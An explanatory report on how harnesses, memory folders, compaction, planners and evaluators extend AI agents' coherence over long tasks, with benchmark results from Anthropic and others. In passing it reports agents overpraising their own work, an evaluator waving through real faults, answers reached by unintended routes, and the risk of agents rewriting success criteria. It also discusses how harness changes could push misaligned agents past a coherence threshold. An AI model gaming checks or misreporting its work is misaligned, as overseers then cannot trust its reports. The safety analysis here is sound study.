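# External memory, harnesses and context management as sources of long-horizon coherence in AI agents

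## What a context window is and what a harness adds

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model pursues a goal by using tools, such as running commands, searching the web and editing files. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, yet agents now work on single tasks for hours or days. The software that makes this possible is called a harness, or a scaffold by some authors. It calls the model repeatedly, runs its tools and decides what text it receives each time. External memory is text that the harness keeps outside the model. Context management is choosing, shortening and replacing the text that the model receives.

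An agent may keep to one plan over a long task because training gave the model that ability, or because the harness uses files and summaries to carry the plan from one stretch of work to the next. How much each contributes is an open question in AI safety. If training contributes most, new models remain the main thing to monitor, but if the harness does, someone could make an existing model a far better long-range planner by rewriting ordinary software, without a new training run that others might notice.

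### Tokens and the context window

A language model works on tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word or a piece of one. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that English averages roughly 1.33 tokens a word, which puts *The Great Gatsby* at about 64,000 tokens and *War and Peace* at about 753,000. The context window is the amount of text, measured in tokens, that a model can take into account at one time. Anthropic's developer page *Context windows* lists windows of 1 million tokens for recent Claude models and 200,000 for the others. Everything in a request counts towards the limit: standing instructions, tool descriptions, earlier messages, tool results and images. The model's output also counts, including any reasoning it writes before its answer.

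A window can therefore hold a long Russian novel, but it holds nothing from the previous call unless somebody supplies it again. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed during ordinary use, so they store nothing from a conversation. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the interface is stateless by default, so each request must include the full conversation history. A beta option lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation for a few minutes instead. Developers can also write earlier replies themselves and submit them as the model's own. Apart from its training, the model has only the text the harness supplies.

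### One turn of the agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the procedure at the core of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose a user asks for a diagram in a project's README file.

1. The harness assembles the context. It joins the standing instructions, the list of available tools, a note on the working folder and the user's request.
2. The harness calls the model, which takes in these tokens and produces new ones. Here the output is a request to print the README file.
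3. The harness runs the tool. The model produces only text; the harness executes the command.
4. The harness appends the request and its result to the context, then calls the model again with the longer text.

The loop ends when the output contains no tool request, only a message to the user, such as confirmation that the diagram is in place.

Each pass adds text and removes none. If, for illustration, each pass adds 2,000 tokens, a 200,000-token window is full after 100 passes and a million-token window after 500. The total processing grows faster than the history. Call number *n* processes about 2,000*n* tokens, so a hundred calls process 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 10.1 million tokens, about fifty times the size of the 200,000-token window. Bolin acknowledges this quadratic growth and explains that Codex reduces the computation by reusing earlier work on the unchanged opening of the prompt.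 This saves money, but the reused text still occupies the window.

An agent debugging a large program can easily take a hundred turns. If the input exceeds the context window, Anthropic's API returns an error, and if the output reaches the limit, generation stops. A harness that only ran the loop would have to end the task at that point.

### Quality falls before the window is full

A model can't use all the text that fits in its window equally well. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes context rot, a gradual loss of accuracy as tokens accumulate, and offers two causes. The first is that models learn mostly from shorter texts. The second is that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, relates every token to every other, so *n* tokens make *n*² pairs. That is 400 million pairs at 20,000 tokens and 40 billion at 200,000.

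Long inputs weaken some abilities much more than others. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. Recall, which means finding a fact stated somewhere in the text, stayed fairly steady as inputs grew, but state tracking got worse. In a typical state-tracking task, the text describes balls under cups and then a long series of swaps, and the model must work out where each ball ended up. A person with enough time could do this perfectly. On state tracking and on learning a pattern from many observations, some models lost up to 80% of their short-input score by 128,000 tokens. An agent needs state tracking to know which files it has changed and which subtasks remain. The test is harsher than real work in one respect, because the researchers told the models not to solve the state-tracking tasks with code, while an agent with tools can write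 the state down.

In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four models with windows of 200,000 to 256,000 tokens on difficult search questions. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, 58.2% of runs with GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu, ended with the agent giving up or offering a wrong answer that its own reasoning marked as unsure. No run ended because the window was full. Telling the agent to keep searching reduced the rate of such endings only to 57.8%. When the harness instead replaced the history with a summary each time it reached 32,000 tokens, the rate fell to 1.4% and accuracy rose from 33.8% to 49.0%. Much of that gain seems to come from searching for longer, since the average number of tool calls rose from 27.7 to 62.8 and 41.6% of runs now reached a limit without giving any answer.

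Belcak and colleagues go further and question whether agents need long contexts. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol windows of at most 48,000 tokens, and in some settings only 8,000, with the text summarized whenever it neared the limit. Across six sets of long tasks, accuracy stayed between 3.7 points below and 5.6 points above the same model's score with its full history. In the most extreme setting, the harness discarded the conversation after every action and passed on only a written description of the current state. Claude Opus 4.5 still solved 70.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults, compared with 70.0% with its full history, while GPT 5.6 Sol dropped from 84.4% to 82.4%.

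That is good evidence that written text can carry a task from call to call, but weaker evidence about very long runs. With the full history kept, the median run on SWE-bench Verified peaked at 32,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 and 18,000 for GPT 5.6 Sol, so most of these tasks would not have come close to filling a large window. The model also wrote the descriptions itself, and a weaker model might have written worse ones.

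### The devices that carry work further

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, describes an agent as a model plus a harness. It lists six jobs for the harness: turning raw signals from the environment into usable input, managing the context, running the loop, executing actions, storing state, and checking the work. Methods for extending a task past one context window mostly serve four of these jobs: managing the context, running the loop, storing state, and checking the work.

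- A notes file is a file outside the context window that the agent writes and later reads. A to-do list is the simplest kind; several such files together form a memory folder.
- Retrieval fetches selected stored text back into the window when the agent needs it. The agent can hold just a file path or a web link in the meantime.
- Compaction replaces earlier history with a shorter summary so that the same run can continue.
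- A context reset starts again with an empty window and a written handoff from the stretch of work before.
- A session log is a complete record of a run, kept outside the window and open to later reading.
- A planner is a model call, or a separate agent, that breaks the task into steps before the work starts. A reviewer checks the result and sends faults back.
- A sub-agent does one part of the task in a window of its own and returns only a short report, often 1,000 to 2,000 tokens by Anthropic's account.
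- A restart loop is a script that launches the agent again each time it stops, until the task passes a test or the budget runs out.

These devices lose different information. Belcak and colleagues imagine an agent whose tool tosses a coin and reports each result. If the agent keeps only summaries of fixed length, it will eventually lose some of the results, and it will fail if the task requires one of them. A session log that the agent can search removes this problem, provided the agent searches it.

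### Coherence, time horizon and the danger of misaligned goals

Coherence here means keeping actions directed at one goal and consistent with earlier decisions over a long task. No standard test measures it directly. The nearest common measure is the time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time, and finds the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how difficult a task the agent can manage, though it is often misread as how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

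The measure is relevant to coherence because METR excludes tasks that split trivially into independent pieces. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR's model example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only in light of what came before. An agent may still fail such a task because it lacks knowledge or makes a reasoning error, so the horizon reflects coherence together with everything else that success requires. In May 2026, METR added that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task set at the time.

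People who worry about advanced AI often expect it to become goal-directed, which *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) points out that the classic scenario, in which an AI system seizes power as a step towards some goal its makers never intended, requires both the wrong objective and a system that pursues it coherently over a long horizon. An agent with a bad goal that stays coherent for only an hour can do damage, but it cannot carry out a plan that takes a month. The coherence threshold is the level of sustained coherence at which an agent could carry out a long plan of its own, so that misaligned goals become dangerous. Nobody has quantified this threshold, and it probably varies with the plan and with how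 closely people watch the agent.

Hägele and colleagues doubt that failures will look like this. They split a model's error into bias, the consistent part, and variance, the part that changes when the same model tries the same task again:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

A model that picks the same wrong option every time scores 0, and a model whose mistakes are all inconsistent scores 1. Across the paper's tasks, the score rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. The paper concludes that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

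*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical reply, makes the fair objection that this technical sense of incoherence differs from the ordinary one. An agent that finishes 95% of its long tasks and fails the rest in scattered ways has high error-incoherence, even though it holds to a goal very well. The models in the study, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini, are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

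Other evidence also suggests that today's misbehaviour lacks a long-term aim. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes much of it to a drive to appear successful at the current task, made up of various habits that did well in training, rather than to coherent misaligned goals. But *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* suggests that training on long assigned tasks may lead a model to pursue whatever goal it has over the medium term. A harness might provide some of the same persistence from outside the model by storing a goal in a file and adding it to every new context.

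### Changing the harness, changing the model

A fixed-model comparison, which keeps the weights the same and changes only the harness, helps to separate the harness's contribution from the model's. So does changing the model and keeping the harness the same. The BrowseComp scores of Xia and colleagues allow both comparisons for GLM-4.7 and Qwen3.5-397B, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each row of the table shows one model's scores, with a column for each harness.

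| Accuracy on BrowseComp (Xia and colleagues) | Plain loop | Summary at 32,000 tokens | Sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 33.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 35.0% | 46.6% | 54.0% |

GLM-4.7 and Qwen3.5 score almost the same in the plain loop, and a better harness raises either model's score by 10 to 19 points. GLM-4.7 does best with summaries, while Qwen3.5 gains most from sub-agents and leads by 10 points when using them. How much sub-agents help therefore depends on how well the model uses them.

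On some other tasks, the model matters more than the harness. Belcak and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol in the same minimal harness on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and the models scored 47.2% and 87.6% respectively. Adding compaction, at the best of several settings, raised Claude Opus 4.5's score only to 52.8%. Changing the model therefore made a difference of about 40 points and changing the harness fewer than 6, although the researchers varied only how the harness handled history.

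The gain from a harness can also disappear as models improve. Anthropic reported in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) that, for newer models including Claude Opus 5, it deleted over 80% of the standing instructions in Claude Code, its coding agent, and found no measurable loss on its own coding tests. One reading is that the models had learned in their weights the guidance that the harness previously supplied. This example applies more to rules of conduct than to memory. In the same post, Anthropic describes automatic memory and other new ways for Claude Code to load and share context across sessions, so parts of the harness were growing while Anthropic cut the instructions.

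### Three meanings of "abrupt"

People who worry that a new harness could push an AI system over the coherence threshold usually worry that it would do so abruptly, and "abruptly" can refer to three different events.

One is a large gain at fixed weights, where the same model suddenly manages much longer tasks in a new harness. This requires an overhang, meaning that the trained model already has capabilities that could be brought out by using it better. The table above shows small gains of this kind on one type of task.

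Another is the fast spread of a new tool. A harness is ordinary software, so people can copy it and run it with models they already use, without waiting for a training run. How widely a harness spreads is independent of how much it improves performance. One that adds two points could be in wide use within a week, while one that doubles an agent's time horizon could stay inside the company that built it.

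A model's harness can improve after its safety tests are done. When METR evaluates a model, it first tries the model on a small set of tasks to choose a suitable harness, or scaffold, then runs the main test with it. This usually takes at least one to two weeks. The resulting time horizon therefore measures the model and scaffold together. If users later put the same model into a better harness, the published figure understates what it can do. Gains of a few points a month for a year would leave the original test as out of date as a sudden gain of the same total size.

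## Notes files and retrieval: Claude playing Pokémon and searching the web

A folder of text files is one of the simplest ways for an agent to continue work beyond its context window. Anthropic has tested one on Pokémon, difficult web searches and questions about a database. Some of these tests vary the model and others vary the harness.

### How a memory folder works

Anthropic's developer page *Memory tool* describes a folder that Claude manages with six commands: view, create, replace text, insert, delete and rename. The developer's application carries out the commands, as with any other tool. The page gives a customer-service ticket as an example.

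1. A user asks for help with answering the ticket.
2. Claude asks to view the folder. The application returns a list of two files, one on customer-service guidelines and one on refunds.
3. Claude opens the guidelines, which include a rule to address customers by their first names.
4. Claude drafts the reply with that rule in its context. The refunds file stays on disk and takes up only the few tokens of its name.

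The habit of checking the folder comes partly from the harness. When a developer turns the tool on, Anthropic's software adds an instruction to view the folder first, record progress, and assume that the context could disappear at any moment. A goal Claude writes down on Monday can therefore guide a session on Friday, as long as Claude opens the right file and trusts it. Progress files in coding work the same way. Developers can also use a folder alongside compaction, so that a detail missing from the summary survives in a file.

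### Retrieval that the harness performs

With a memory folder, the model decides what to write and which file to open. In many other systems, the harness controls one or both. *IFCMemoryBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that look up information about buildings, distinguishes file-based memory from graphs, which store facts as linked items, and vector stores, which search by similarity of meaning.

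Keyword search, the older method, finds passages that share words with the query. It works well for an error code or a surname, but a search for "timeout" misses a note that the server took too long to respond. A vector store gets around this by using a separate model to turn each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Training gives passages with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The harness turns the query into a vector *q* as well and compares it with each stored vector *p*, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

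similarity = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| |*p*|)

The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and close to 0 when they have little in common. The harness then adds the highest-scoring passages to the context, whether or not the model requested them.

Mem0, a widely used memory system, also automates writing to memory. *The bitter lesson for agent memory* (Kumar, 2026) describes how the harness sends each new turn of a conversation to an extraction model, which reduces it to short standalone facts. The store keeps these facts and drops the original wording. *Agent Memory* (2026), a study of the resources needed to run such systems, finds that extraction greatly shortens the prompt used to answer a question but can require orders of magnitude more processing beforehand. The study also distinguishes agent memory from search over a fixed library, because the agent keeps adding entries that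 may correct or replace old ones.

For coherence, the choice of method probably matters most when nobody has asked a question. An agent in the middle of a task needs to know what it was trying to do and what remains. The note with this information may share neither words nor meaning with what is on the screen, so a similarity search could easily miss it. An agent that opens its to-do list at the start of every session doesn't have this problem.

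### Pokémon Red

Pokémon Red, a Nintendo game from the 1990s, tests memory because it is long and much of what the player needs to know is not on the screen. The player explores towns and caves and collects eight badges by beating gym leaders. A run by Claude takes tens of thousands of steps, and in each step Claude looks at the screen and chooses what to press.

Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), an article from April, compares two models 14,000 steps into the game. Sonnet 3.5 had written 31 files and was still in the second town. Opus 4.6 had 10 files, organised into folders, and three badges. (Sonnet and Opus are two sizes of Claude, Opus being the larger, and higher numbers mark later versions.)

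The notes differ even more than the counts. Sonnet 3.5 used the folder to transcribe what characters in the game said. Two of its files covered nearly the same facts about caterpillar-like Pokémon, and one began "Caterpie and Weedle are both caterpillar Pokémon," a fact that doesn't help a player decide where to go next. Opus 4.6 kept a file of lessons from its own failures. One entry names the attack that will knock out a particular opponent before it can put the player's Pokémon to sleep and trap it. Another records that a wall is solid along its whole length, with the coordinates and the step at which Claude confirmed this. Either note can keep Claude from repeating a mistake in a later session.

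Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (November 2026) makes a similar comparison at about 10,000 steps. According to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese account, Sonnet 3.7 had one badge and 413 files in 225 folders, with a file for every battle, item and character it met. Fable 5, a much newer Claude model, had four badges and ten files. InternetUA's *Аналіз минулого досвіду. Anthropic навчила Claude бачити сни та виправляти власні помилки* (2026) gives the notes' sizes as about 978,000 and 43,400 characters. Assuming six characters and 1.33 tokens per word, that is roughly 217,000 and 9,600 tokens. Sonnet 3.7's notes would have overflowed a 200,000-token window, while Fable 5's would have filled less than a twentieth of it.

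Sonnet 3.7's notes also went out of date as the game changed, and maintaining them took up more and more of the run. At around 10,000 steps it began a fourth "main" set of folders, and over the next 17 steps it created six files, deleted nine and did not move in the game. Fable 5 left out anything the screen already displayed, such as its money and position, and kept plans, routes and tested rules. After seven failed attempts to catch one of the easiest Pokémon in the game, for instance, it noted that changing the timing of its button presses had worked.

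This evidence fits the view that newer models have learned what is worth writing down, but it is anecdotal. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*, an essay on the public runs, notes that their developer, David Hershey of Anthropic, changed the harness fairly often between models. At various times it included a second Claude that criticised the first, hints about the graphics, and limits on memory files. For Opus 4.7, which finished the game in May 2026, Hershey added tools for zooming in on the screen and storing screenshots, and let the model queue more button presses in one step. Nobody knows how the older models would have done in the later harness, because a full run is too long and expensive to repeat for every combination.

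Progress in the game also depends on things other than memory. Opus 4.6 reached the last cave in about 30,000 steps and then stayed there for months, largely because it failed to recognise the floor switches in a puzzle, which Opus 4.7 could see. One commenter on the essay recalls that Opus 4.6 had once written down what a switch looked like, which helped, but then deleted the note while tidying its folder. The models' training data also included walkthroughs of the game.

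The same essay gives a better clue to what a harness can do in its account of Google's Gemini. With a stronger harness than Claude's, Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the companion game, Pokémon Blue, in May 2025, a year before Claude finished Red. Later Gemini runs used less and less help. About two months before Claude finished, one succeeded in a harness comparable to Claude's, without the map, the route-finding agent or the puzzle-solving agent. The extra infrastructure may therefore have brought this milestone forward by up to about ten months. Most of that help was with seeing and planning, though, and memory may have had little to do with it.

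### Searching the web

Web-search benchmarks have definite answers and take less time than Pokémon, which makes controlled comparisons easier. *Agent Harness Design* reports several such comparisons on BrowseComp and one on BrowseComp-Plus, a variant where the agent searches a fixed collection of documents.

| Test | Constant | Varied | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Compaction setup | Model: Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 | 43%, 68%, 84% |
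| BrowseComp-Plus | Sonnet 4.5 | Without and with a memory folder | 60.4%, 67.2% |
| BrowseComp | Opus 4.6 | Without and with filtering of tool outputs | 45.3%, 61.6% |

The top row varies the model. Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% whatever its compaction budget, while Opus 4.5 rose to 68% and Opus 4.6 to 84% as the budget grew. A larger budget presumably lets the agent search for longer, through more rounds of summaries. Anthropic attributes the difference to newer models being better at choosing what to remember. That may be part of it, but Opus 4.6 may also write better queries or reason better about what it finds, and we can't tell these effects apart from the scores. Compaction may still have helped Sonnet 4.5, because every point on its flat line already includes compaction. Summaries clearly helped GLM-4.7 in the tests by Xia and colleagues.

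In the other two rows the model stays the same, so the gains of 6.8 and 16.3 points come from the harness. The larger gain comes from filtering search results and involves no stored notes. In a plain loop, every search result goes into the context in full. With filtering, Claude writes a short program that calls the tool and returns only the relevant part, such as one column of a large table. The harness makes this possible, but the model has to write the filter, so the gain might be much smaller for a model that is worse at programming. Anthropic doesn't report the test for such a model.

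Opus 4.6 appears in the table twice, at 45.3% and 84%. That 39-point gap is nearly as wide as the 41-point gap between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in the compaction test. The two Opus 4.6 setups probably differ in several ways, including how long the agent could search, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of them. Still, anyone who had tested Opus 4.6 only in the weaker setup would have badly underestimated it as a web researcher.

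Anthropic ran all these tests on its own models, and the article gives no margins of error. In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the best single-agent score from 83.97% to 83.73% after an improved check found three more questions the model had answered by an unintended route. Sub-agents raised the corrected score to 86.57%.

### Reading the notes

A memory folder helps only if the model opens it. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) introduced CL-Bench, a set of tasks for measuring whether agents improve with experience. Anthropic used one of these tasks, in which Claude answers a series of questions by querying a database. After each attempt, Claude sees the correct answer and can write a note. The next question starts in an empty context, with only the memory folder carried over.

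机器之心 reports that Sonnet 4.6 read its notes before answering less than half the time. The notes were scattered guesses about why earlier answers had been wrong, and Claude rarely tested them. Anthropic then added a single instruction to read the folder first and verify each guess, and the score nearly doubled. This is the clearest sign of an overhang among the results here, because the weights and the folder stayed the same. Sonnet 5 read its notes first nine times out of ten without being told to. The right prompt therefore gave people the gain early, before the next model largely internalised it.

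Instructions can also do harm. When Anthropic told Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 to record only their failures, both lost most of the benefit of memory. Without instructions on what to record, the newer models wrote down rules along with how they had checked them. Park (2026), in *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)*, reports that memory raised the average score on this task from 0.655 to 0.838 for Opus 5.5 and from 0.644 to 0.833 for Sonnet 5.5. Opus 5 gained more, about 0.26, because it started lower, at 0.564, and finished almost level with the other two.

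These scores compare using notes with using none. Asawa and colleagues made a more demanding comparison across the whole benchmark, between dedicated memory systems and agents that just kept their earlier experience in the context window. The agents that relied on the context window performed better. Agents of both kinds often read too much into their latest observations or failed to reuse what they had learned. Earlier experience can only stay in the window while it fits, so the result is weak evidence about work that runs for days.

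### Dreaming

An agent has to choose what to write down before it knows what it will need, and a mistaken note can mislead every session that reads it. Anthropic addresses these problems with a process it calls dreaming, which it announced on 6 May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026). Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes dreaming as a scheduled job that runs between sessions. Claude rereads the records of past sessions and the existing notes, looks for recurring mistakes and useful patterns, and rewrites the notes without changing the model's weights. Developers can apply the changes automatically or review them first.

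The November article tests this on a mistake from Pokémon. The way east runs through a cave called Mt. Moon, and a one-way drop near its entrance sends the player back towards the start. Claude had noted that a nearby building, which it used as a landmark, was on the far side of the mountain, when it was on the near side. So when Claude left the building, it recorded Mt. Moon as finished, walked off the drop and concluded that it had gone too far west. It did this three times, then retreated to an earlier town and never reached the next city. When Anthropic ran the dreaming process on the same folder, Claude checked the notes against the session records and corrected the error. With the corrected notes, it went through the cave and reached the city.

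This is a clear demonstration, though of only one error in one game. It also shows that consistency can be a misleading measure of coherence, because Claude's behaviour with the bad note was quite consistent with its earlier decisions. The evidence from commercial use is weaker. Anthropic reports that completion rates rose about sixfold with dreaming in tests by Harvey, which makes legal software. A rate can rise sixfold only if it starts below about 17%, so Harvey's agents must have been failing most of these tasks beforehand.

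Dreaming can also move a note to the top of the memory, where the harness loads it into every new session, so the agent doesn't have to look for it. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of MEMORY.md this way. This is probably the most dependable way to keep a goal in the agent's context during a long task, but it would preserve a wrong note or an unwanted goal equally well.

### Written notes against searching the record

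In the same article, Anthropic also compared notes written by Claude with direct search of the original material. The material was about 350,000 internal files (some 420 million tokens) from Stainless, a software company that Anthropic had bought. Over 128 sessions, agents running Opus 5 used dreaming to build a wiki, a set of linked pages about the files. Anthropic then asked 25 questions and graded the answers against a list of criteria. With only the wiki, Claude met 48% of the criteria, up from 13% when the wiki came from two sessions. With only a search tool, it met 53%. With both, it met 61% and used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question, not counting the tokens used to build the wiki.

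The wiki helped more when the answer was spread across several documents. On 24 questions about company mergers, more than half of which needed information from several files, Claude scored 87% with a wiki and 73% with search alone. When a single file usually held the answer, the wiki did not clearly help. In one case, the wiki Claude wrote to summarize ten documents was 1.77 times their size.

Kumar, who writes for the software company Hatchery, argues that agents need much less of this machinery. Hatchery let an agent search its own complete log with database queries. Kumar reports that this matched or beat specialised memory systems on all the major memory benchmarks, and that results improved with better models. Dreaming added nothing for strong models. Kumar's explanation, which is similar to Belcak and colleagues' coin-toss example, is that notes lose details a later question may need,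 while a full log keeps them. Hatchery is promoting its own approach, but the Stainless result partly supports it, since search alone beat the wiki alone. The two companies disagree on whether notes add anything to search, and the answer may depend on the task. Kumar still recommends some notes, in the form of layers of summaries derived from a log that never changes.

Outdated notes may be worse than none. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, describes a study that tested agents after some facts they had learned were no longer true. An agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21, while one with no memory scored 0.31.

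## Planners, handoff files and reviewers: Anthropic's application builder

Notes preserve what an agent has learned, but an agent that builds a large program also has to choose what to do next and judge when it has finished. Anthropic has built harnesses that help with both, and usually tests them by requesting a web application in a sentence or two. Over three Claude models, it added parts to the harness and then removed some of them. The removals suggest which tasks the models had become able to do without the harness's help.

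### The November 2025 harness

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* reported that Opus 4.5, running in a loop with compaction, fell short of building a production-quality application from a request such as "build a clone of claude.ai", Anthropic's chat website. The failures followed two patterns. In the first, Claude often tried to build the whole application at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature. In the next session, it found half-written, undocumented code and spent much of its time getting the basic program to work again. Compaction did not reliably prevent this, because the summary did not always include clear instructions. The second pattern appeared later in a project, when Claude would start a new session, see a good deal of working software and declare the job done.

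Anthropic's remedy was to give the first session a prompt of its own. This session, the initializer, prepares the project for the sessions that follow. It writes:

- a setup script that later sessions run to start the program;
- a list of features, with over 200 entries for the chat website, each marked as failing;
- a progress file, where each session records what it has done;
- a first commit, or saved snapshot, in Git, a system that keeps earlier versions of the code.

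The entries in the feature list are specific. The one for the "New Chat" button has five steps, from opening the main page to checking that the new conversation appears in the sidebar.

Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk about their work at Anthropic, set out what each later session does:

1. It finds the working folder and reads the progress file.
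2. It runs the setup script and a quick test to confirm that the program still works.
3. It picks exactly one feature that does not yet pass.
4. It builds the feature and tries it out in a real browser.
5. If the feature works, it commits the code and marks the entry as passing.
6. If any features remain, the harness starts another session with an empty context.

The list addresses both failures. One feature is usually small enough to finish in a session, and an agent that starts a session with a working program can see that, say, 140 entries are still marked as failing. Much of the agent's persistence therefore comes from this file. This works only if the agent leaves the entries alone, since it could finish early by changing what counts as success. Anthropic chose JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary text. Anthropic's *Prompting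 best practices* also recommends telling Claude that removing or editing tests is unacceptable.

In its advice on long scientific programming tasks, Anthropic calls failed approaches the most important thing to record in the progress file, because later sessions may otherwise repeat them. Its sample entry names a method for solving equations, the reason it failed and the method that replaced it. Anthropic also recommends recording the current status and completed tasks. This fits the database test, where notes on failures alone were of little use.

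Wilson acknowledged in the talk that a detailed list has a drawback. The initializer could write down hundreds of features before anyone had built anything, and later sessions had to carry out its mistaken design decisions. In such cases the agent followed a bad plan very closely.

### Context anxiety and context resets

Starting each session with an empty window also dealt with a tendency of Sonnet 4.5, the model for which Anthropic first built this harness, to wrap up as it approached what it took to be its context limit, even if the task was incomplete. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development*, a March 2026 article by Prithvi Rajasekaran, calls this "context anxiety". The term describes behaviour and doesn't imply that the model feels anything. Context anxiety differs from context rot because the agent may still be working well when it stops.

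A model needs some idea of where its context window ends to hurry as it nears the limit. Sonnet 4.5 was one of several Claude models that could track how much of their window remained, which may have encouraged it to hurry.

Compaction frees up space, but it wasn't enough to stop Sonnet 4.5 from hurrying. Rajasekaran attributes this to the same agent carrying on with a shortened history, without a clean slate. Perhaps the model infers from the summary that it is deep into a long job, but that is a guess. A context reset provides a clean slate because a new agent takes over from a written handoff, with no long history and plenty of room before its context limit. However, the handoff has to contain everything the new agent needs, and each reset adds delay, token use and complexity.

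When Anthropic ran the same harness with Opus 4.5, the habit was gone. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the resets as having become "dead weight", and Rajasekaran dropped them, running the agents in one continuous session with automatic compaction. In the talk, Prabaker placed the change one model later, between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic's written accounts all place it at Opus 4.5, which is probably right, but the disagreement suggests that the company relied more on developers' impressions than on a standard measurement.

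Context anxiety is a small example of an overhang. Sonnet 4.5 could do more of the task than it did, and restarting it let it do more without any change to its weights. A simple harness change could quickly remove this kind of limit, where a bad habit holds back a capable model. Training then eliminated the habit in the next model, after which the restarts added only overhead.

*Lost in Context* (2026) offers some evidence from outside Anthropic. It looked for signs of context anxiety in the reasoning that several models wrote while solving puzzles. When these signs appeared in Tower of Hanoi puzzles (moving discs between pegs) or in searches for the shortest path through a network, accuracy was markedly lower and outputs were shorter. The accuracy comparison did not adjust for puzzle difficulty, so harder puzzles may explain part of the gap by prompting both the anxious remarks and the errors.

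The habit has not vanished completely. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, that model occasionally proposes a new session or trims its own work when a session gets very long, mostly when the harness displays a countdown of remaining tokens. Anthropic advises hiding the countdown or, failing that, telling the model that it has ample context left. The harness causes part of the problem here, and removing the countdown may be enough to fix it.

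### The planner, the generator and the evaluator

Agents also tend to praise their own work, even when a person would find it plainly mediocre, and resets don't fix this. To correct it, Rajasekaran had a separate agent judge the work in the March 2026 harness. The idea came from generative adversarial networks, in which one network is trained to produce images, for example, and another to tell them from real ones. The harness borrows only this division of roles and doesn't update any model's weights.

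Rajasekaran first tried pairing a builder with a reviewer on web page design. One agent built a page, and another opened it in a browser and scored it for design quality, originality, craft and functionality. The builder then revised the page, and the cycle repeated for 5 to 15 rounds. When asked for a Dutch art museum's website, Claude spent nine rounds refining a dark landing page. In the tenth, it discarded the page and built a three-dimensional room with pictures on the walls and doorways leading to other galleries. A reviewer can therefore lead an agent to abandon a direction as well as keep to one. Rajasekaran regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to later ones.

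For whole applications the harness has three roles:

- The planner turns a prompt of one to four sentences into a full specification. Its instructions are to be ambitious about features and to leave out technical detail, because an early technical mistake would spread to everything built on it.
- The generator builds the application in sprints, one feature at a time.
- The evaluator uses the running program as a customer would, clicking through pages and checking what the database has stored. It scores the sprint on several criteria, and a score below the minimum on any of them sends the work back with a list of faults.

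Before each sprint, the generator proposes what it will build and how to test it. The evaluator objects if the proposal is too large or the tests are too weak, and the two exchange files until they agree on a sprint contract. The contract for one sprint, on a game level editor, had 27 criteria. These contracts let the planner leave technical details vague while still giving the evaluator exact criteria to check.

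The agents also don't have to remember to open the specification file. Prabaker explained that the harness regularly inserts the original specification into the generator's and evaluator's sessions. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) uses a lighter version of the same method, in which one model maintains its own plan and the harness attaches the current version to every call.

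Using a separate evaluator did not guarantee good evaluation. In early runs, Claude found real faults, dismissed them as minor and approved the work. Over several rounds, Rajasekaran read the logs, looked for cases where Claude's judgement differed from a person's and rewrote the instructions. Part of the harness's contribution was therefore Rajasekaran's own judgement, written into those instructions. The team also tried showing the evaluator a record of the generator's work but preferred to withhold it, because the generator's misplaced confidence could carry over into the evaluation.

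### The retro game maker

The best-known result is a comparison on one prompt, which asked for a program for making simple two-dimensional video games. The program had to include a level editor, an editor for sprites (the small images that represent characters and objects) and a mode for playing the finished game. Rajasekaran ran the prompt twice with Opus 4.5, once as a single agent and once in the full harness.

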